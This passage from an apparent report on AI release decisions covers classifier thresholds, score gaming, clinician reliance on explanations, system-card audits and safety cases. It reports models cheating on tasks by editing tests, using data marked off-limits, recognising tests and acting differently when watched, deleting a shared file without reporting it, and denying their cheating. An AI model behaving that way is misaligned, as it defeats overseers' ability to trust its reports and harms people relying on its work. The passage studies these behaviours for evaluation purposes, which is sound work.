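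The same reasoning can set the limit on bad cases. Let *D* be the cost of delay for each correct answer that patients would otherwise have received, *H* the harm from a wrong answer, and *w* the share of cue-based answers that would turn out wrong in use. Release is worthwhile as long as the expected harm is smaller than the cost of delay, which puts the limit at

*D* / (*w* × *H*).

In the clinic where 40% of the lesions in each class had a sticker, half of Model B's sticker-based answers were wrong, so *w* was 0.5. If a wrong answer does 40 times as much harm as a delayed one, the limit is 1 / (0.5 × 40), or 5%. If it does 100 times as much, the limit falls to 2%. If patients have no other access to a skin specialist and a delayed answer does twice as much harm, the 5% limit rises to 10%.

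A stricter limit also requires a larger sample. Even if evaluators find no bad cases, they must check 189 answers before the model can pass a 2% limit, compared with 73 for a 5% limit. The estimates of losses from delay and harm from missed faults are rough, and the people who supply them may have an interest in the outcome. Developers bear much of the loss from delay, while patients bear most of the harm from a missed fault, so both should have a say in the estimates.

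### Outcomes besides yes and no

A model that fails the rule may still be useful under conditions, and the rule can specify them in advance:

- The clinics can use the model more narrowly. In the example, the first two clinics could use it while the third waits, provided that they also agree not to start using stickers.
- A doctor can review some or all of the answers. Orgad and colleagues describe systems that use signals from inside a model to predict where it will fail and pass those cases to someone or something else.
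- The developers can repair the model and have it tested again. The second test needs new photographs, because the developers will have studied the failures from the first.
- The developers can withhold the model, if the harm is severe and none of these measures would prevent it.

Human review is the least reliable of these, though it is the easiest to promise. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists each classified 24 cases, first alone and then with a model's advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by 7. On those figures, advice improves overall accuracy only if it is right more than 70% of the time. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a diagnostic aid were right 62.5% of the time when the aid was right and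 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. If a release depends on human review, the evaluators should test the reviewers and the model together.

### When developers aim for the score

Once release depends on a published score, developers will work to raise it. Some of that work, such as collecting photographs of malignant lesions with stickers, will improve the model. But the score can also rise while the model stays as dangerous as before.

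The simplest way to pass by luck is to keep trying. Suppose developers train 20 versions of a model, each with a true share of bad cases of exactly 5%, and test each on a fresh sample of 600 answers. Each version has a 2% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. This can happen without cheating, because developers normally train many versions and submit the best. The rule should therefore limit the number of attempts, and evaluators should report how many there were.

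Training can also make the detector worse without changing how often the model uses the cue. Suppose the detector catches 70% of bad cases and the model's true share is 11.8%. If the developers train the model until its explanations look acceptable to the detector, the catch rate might fall to 35%. The detector would then flag 5.9% of the answers, and an evaluator who still used the old catch rate would calculate a true share of 5.7%, when it was still 11.8%. Evaluators therefore need to measure the catch rate again on each new version.

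A third possibility is that the developers remove the named cue and leave others. A model that no longer responds to stickers may still respond to rulers or ink marks, and the published rule would not detect this. Evaluators can publish the kind of evidence they require but keep the test photographs and some of the cues secret. They can also measure something the developers did not train on, such as accuracy at a hospital whose data the developers have never had. The judge models described earlier improved much more on the kind of reasons they had trained on than on reasons from other annotators.

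### Whether people spot a defective model

A rule of this kind leaves little to personal judgement, but in practice people often look at some explanations and form an opinion. Two experiments tested how well that works for release decisions. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for three ways of making heatmaps.

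| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on a shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. Most said the heatmap for the model with the shortcut did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but their ratings of that model varied widely and some still recommended it. A shortcut leaves the predictions looking right, so testers who rely on predictions will miss it.

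In their later study of 200 people, Adebayo and colleagues found that only participants who had both a warning about shortcuts and concept scores (TCAV) rejected the defective model. The warning also lowered the normal model's median rating from 4 to 3 among participants with concept scores and those without any explanation. Participants with heatmaps gave the normal model a 4 and the defective one a 3, with or without a warning. Warned participants without any explanation rated the defective model higher than the normal one, at 4 versus 3. A warning alone can therefore make people more suspicious of a normal model without making them better at identifying a defective one.

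### Whether explanations protect doctors from a biased model

Most other studies concern doctors who use a model on individual patients. They matter for release because developers often offer explanations as a safeguard against the model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) reports the largest test of that idea for heatmap-like explanations. In this randomised trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

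Each participant saw two cases without a model, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Participants were randomly assigned to see the predictions with image-based explanations (226 participants) or without them (231). Without a model, participants' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
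|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard, with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, explanations made a difference of 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.2, so the trial doesn't prove that explanations are useless against bias. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave about 4 of the 11.3 lost points unrecovered. The participants judged written cases and saw only three biased predictions each, so they had little chance to learn what was wrong with the model.

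A smaller study suggests that the average effect is a poor guide to how any one doctor will respond. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the training data. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days with the estimates, and then to 14.3 days with the explanations. The second change could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.6), and some clinicians got worse. One went from agreeing with the model on 49% of the images to 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%. Neither the clinicians' age nor their experience predicted who would benefit. They became slightly more confident at each stage, but even with the model's help they did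 worse than the model alone, which had an average error of 9.4 days.

### Larger reviews and the placebo problem

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations based on concepts or similar examples improved decisions in several of them. Heatmaps more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, and had less clear effects on their decisions. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' results for concept scores, but the reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

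Two other reviews show why the average effect is hard to estimate. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often increased trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes led clinicians to accept wrong advice. It also found that clinicians often couldn't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

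The largest synthesis covers many kinds of work besides medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Guo and colleagues point out that an earlier meta-analysis of 370 comparisons, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found no significant benefit from explanations. The newer result may reflect better explanations, since a generative model can state reasons in words. It may also reflect other differences between studies with and without explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues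 describe it as exploratory.

Even a clear gain in accuracy may not come from the explanation's content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Heatmaps of the important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps of random words raised it by 7, and the intervals overlap (7 to 13 and 3 to 10). Much of the benefit may have come from having any highlights, perhaps because people read more carefully or trusted the model's prediction more. In a second experiment, on whether product reviews were positive, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues calculated that most of those explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgements had missed, so the experimenters could have predicted the poor result from a pilot without explanations.

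They also set up a task closer to a release decision, working out whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The evidence was a list of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder. Showing one feature made no difference to accuracy, showing three raised it by 2 points, and showing five raised it by 4. An ideal user would have got nearly all the available information from the first three. But the decision-maker was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person, so the result is weak evidence of how a human auditor would do.

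An organisation that relies on human reviewers can measure their performance before release. It can add to their normal work some cases that the model is known to get wrong because of a shortcut, and give some reviewers real explanations, some random ones and some none. The release rule can then include the share of these planted errors that reviewers catch, with its own limit and interval.

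## How developers and regulators use this kind of evidence

When leading AI developers release a major model, they usually publish a long report on it, often called a system card. Part of the card rates, in plain terms, behaviour such as deceiving people, flattering them or cheating on tasks. These scores measure behaviour, but they often bear on the model's reasons too. For example, a coding agent that passes its tests by editing them has taken a shortcut, and so has a model that praises an essay because the writer seems proud of it.

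Developers automate most of this scoring. In an automated audit, one language model sets up a scenario, the model under test responds, and another language model reads and rates the transcript. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) includes some of the auditor's instructions. In one scenario, the auditor has the model train a content filter, with a benchmark deciding which filter the company will use, and supplies real user data marked "Do Not Use". This tests whether the model uses the data anyway.

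Developers usually report the ratings as a comparison with earlier models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deception and helping users to misuse the model, was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. An overall level can hide a rare but serious fault, and a judge model from the same developer may share the tendencies it is meant to detect. A worse result does not necessarily delay a release. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, which, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), posed very low alignment risk, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

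### Reading a model's internals before release

A model may behave well in an audit because it has detected signs of a test. Relying on those signs is a shortcut, since they may be missing in real use. Anthropic's researchers looked for this problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by examining its internal features. As training progressed, one feature, labelled "fake or suspicious content", became more active in response to scenarios built to tempt the model into misbehaving.

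The researchers suppressed this feature and repeated the audits. In the content-filter scenario, the ordinary model had refused to use the marked data, but with the feature suppressed, it used the data while writing that this violated the policy. In another scenario, the model managed mining equipment in the Democratic Republic of Congo and discovered that toxic runoff was reaching villages. The ordinary model identified the situation as a test and declined to continue. With the feature suppressed, it kept production going after 47 people had arrived at a clinic with acute poisoning.

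Single transcripts vary by chance, but Anthropic found across many audits that suppressing features related to recognising tests generally made unethical behaviour more common. Even with them suppressed, the model never behaved worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, so its improvement over them can't have come entirely from recognising tests.

The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour when nobody altered them. They sampled ten responses to each of 100 prompts that invited misbehaviour. They used an earlier version of the model because so many of the final version's responses mentioned being tested that too few others remained to compare. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so they account for a small part of the variation.

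Anthropic suggests that detecting a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles, which would be an innocent explanation for the results. Another possibility is that the feature also responds to real wrongdoing, since that is suspicious too. Suppressing the feature could then remove a good reason for caution along with the shortcut. More realistic tests, which Anthropic concluded it needed, would help distinguish these explanations.

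After auditing the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic recommended making such audits a standard part of testing before release, but its conclusions don't mention any change to that model's release. Orgad and colleagues cite the audit as one of the better examples of interpretability research that leads to action, which they define as a decision people would not have made without the finding. By that definition, the audit's clearest published effect was on plans for future testing.

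The evidence had more formal power in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in 2026 as its most capable model so far. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card's alignment assessment, describes a new 24-hour testing window. Anthropic's own staff could not use the model in agentic tools until a team from alignment, interpretability and security had run about a dozen assessments in parallel. The assessment could have blocked internal use, but the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the model passed. The most concerning behaviours, which would have mattered most to that decision, came to light only afterwards.

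Anthropic interpreted those behaviours partly by examining the model's internals. It trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same online summary, lists feature labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". During forbidden actions, features for breaking rules and concealment were often active even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of either.

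Anthropic reported that the later Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". "Aware" is a strong word for the activity of labelled features, because a feature for rule-breaking could also be active when a model is only processing text about rules. But if this interpretation is right, the model recognised that the actions were forbidden, so better instructions about what is forbidden would be unlikely to solve the problem. This finding did not prevent a release either, and Anthropic made the same underlying model available to the public as Claude Fable 5.

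Evidence about a model's reasons can also be harder to obtain for a newer model than for an earlier one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An outside count of cheating

Most of these results come from developers testing their own models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched an outside measure, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks counts how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file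 that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

The table combines rates from the tracker with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article about the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
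| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is too large to be an accident of scoring. The small differences near the top are harder to interpret, because each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in only one scenario would average 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of that scenario's runs, and 4% if it cheated in all of them. A company whose work resembles that scenario should check the scenario's own rate before relying on the average.

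Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It launched the tracker after the models in the table had been released, so the published rates came too late for those release decisions. The rates are more useful to companies choosing which model to adopt.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for testing it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

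### Where reasons fit in a safety case

Developers and regulators still need an argument for what scores like these imply. A safety case is a document meant to provide that argument, using evidence to support the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual structure, in which evidence supports claims and an argument explains how the evidence supports them.

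For the melanoma classifier in the earlier example, the main claim would be that it is safe enough for family doctors to use. A supporting claim is that its correct answers rarely depend on stickers, and the evidence for this is the sticker test. The argument is that if stickers seldom change the answer in the test, they will seldom do so in the clinics. A critic can challenge any of these parts, for instance by pointing out that one clinic uses a different kind of sticker.

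Evidence about a model's reasons is most useful for judging whether a model that tests well will also work well in use, which accuracy alone can't show. Lee and colleagues list "mechanistic" evidence, about a system's inner workings, as one of seven families of evidence, alongside test results, expert judgement and records from real use. But they point out that nobody can yet trace cause and effect through a large neural network as engineers can through a machine. A supplier may also update a language model without telling the organisation that uses it, so that the safety case describes a model that is no longer running.

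A developer can also try to make a safety case that doesn't depend on the model's reasons. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for the risk that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro might secretly pursue aims of its own. Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation, so it is enough to show that the model lacks either ability. If this argument works, it holds whatever the model's aims are, but only until a model has both abilities. After that, a developer would need evidence about the model's aims and reasons, or about the controls around it.

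*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument for about one day a week over three months, with little contact with Google DeepMind. They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument along with its tests. But they couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research.

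The safety case also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It covered "internal deployment" but left unclear whether that meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also left unclear whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory.

The reviewers' strongest objection was to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These incidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and do enormous damage before anyone stops it, though both were accidents and so don't show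 that deliberate sabotage would have escaped notice. The reviewers also noted that the safety case depends on the model lacking some abilities, such as awareness of its situation, that developers are working to improve because they make products more useful. Anyone making a safety case of this kind needs to state which new results would invalidate it.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

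A good safety case is of little use if the person approving the release hasn't understood it, which is more likely when releases are rushed and AI writes the documents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers record their own understanding and have others assess it. The decision-maker would sign a statement claiming to understand four things well enough: the system and its surroundings, the safety argument, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each one, the decision-maker would have to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The statement would also list what the person does not understand and whether it matters.

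For the melanoma classifier, an assessor could ask a hospital director to predict what would happen if a clinic began putting stickers beside suspicious lesions. The director would need to understand the sticker test to answer, since knowing only the accuracy and the average overlap score would not be enough. A director who understood the test would also know which change in clinic routine should lead to a new one.

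Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code, and on a book's argument about the risk of human extinction from AI. In both cases they could set out what a decision-maker would need to understand and write questions to test it. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so there is no evidence that people who pass them make better decisions. The researchers also found that a company using a general-purpose model would benefit from having a safety case for that model, which it could include in its own safety case. Leading developers do not currently provide one.

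### A limit that is not in human terms

All of these measures depend on people agreeing about what counts as deception, cheating or severe harm. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that avoids such disagreements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th token before seeing it, then over *N* tokens

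loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises a proposal under which each developer could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one prediction and 0.25 in another would have a loss of 1.04 and a perplexity of 2.8, as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

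A measure like this doesn't require anyone to mark images, grade reasons or settle disputes between annotators. Developers calculate it before the training that turns a model into an assistant, so a learned tendency to behave well for evaluators can't affect the result. It also covers gains from both better methods and more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for use alongside other measures.

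The main drawback of measuring a model by its loss is that a figure such as 0.76 doesn't show what the model will do, so people have to connect it with something they care about. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports how OpenAI did this. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when their loss reached about 0.76. This comparison gives a rough idea of ability, but two models with the same loss could still deceive people at very different rates.

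Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. The first is that it doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher means more capable.

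| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.90, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Three Claude Sonnet models also had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

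The other drawbacks come from how developers could respond to a limit. They could change the loss by adjusting the training data or the test format, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The same problem arises when developers train a model to satisfy a published score for its reasons. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would escape such a limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models' capability, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

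Each company measures loss on its own private code, so the trends can be compared between companies but not the levels. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also raises the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's two essays on limits mentioned this idea.

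The two sides disagree less about human terms than the choice of perplexity suggests. Pachocki's proposal uses perplexity to determine when a developer must stop, but it lets the developer continue only after showing that it can understand and monitor its models. Evidence of that kind is still the weakest. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that it lacked good methods for deciding when, and how far, to trust a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

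### What US and EU rules require

Neither US rules for medical AI nor the EU AI Act requires measuring how well a model's reasons match people's, though both call for related things.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses disease from medical images as a medical device. For most such products, the developer has to show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers report performance for different groups of patients. These figures can expose a shortcut that works for one group and fails for another, but they don't identify the cue the model relies on.

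The closest US law comes to requiring reasons for a model's output is an exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, such as a melanoma classifier. It also doesn't require a test of whether the stated basis determined the software's output.

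The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats many AI medical devices as high-risk. Developers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set beforehand, much like a release rule. They must also make the systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it. A developer could meet these requirements with accuracy tests, clear instructions and a way to reject the output. The Act doesn't require an experiment testing whether doctors notice when the system relies on a shortcut.

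People affected by some high-risk decisions, such as those about credit, also have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk duties from August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers should check the amended text before planning a release. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable of these models must evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce serious risks. They may include readings of a model's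 internals, but the Act does not require this.
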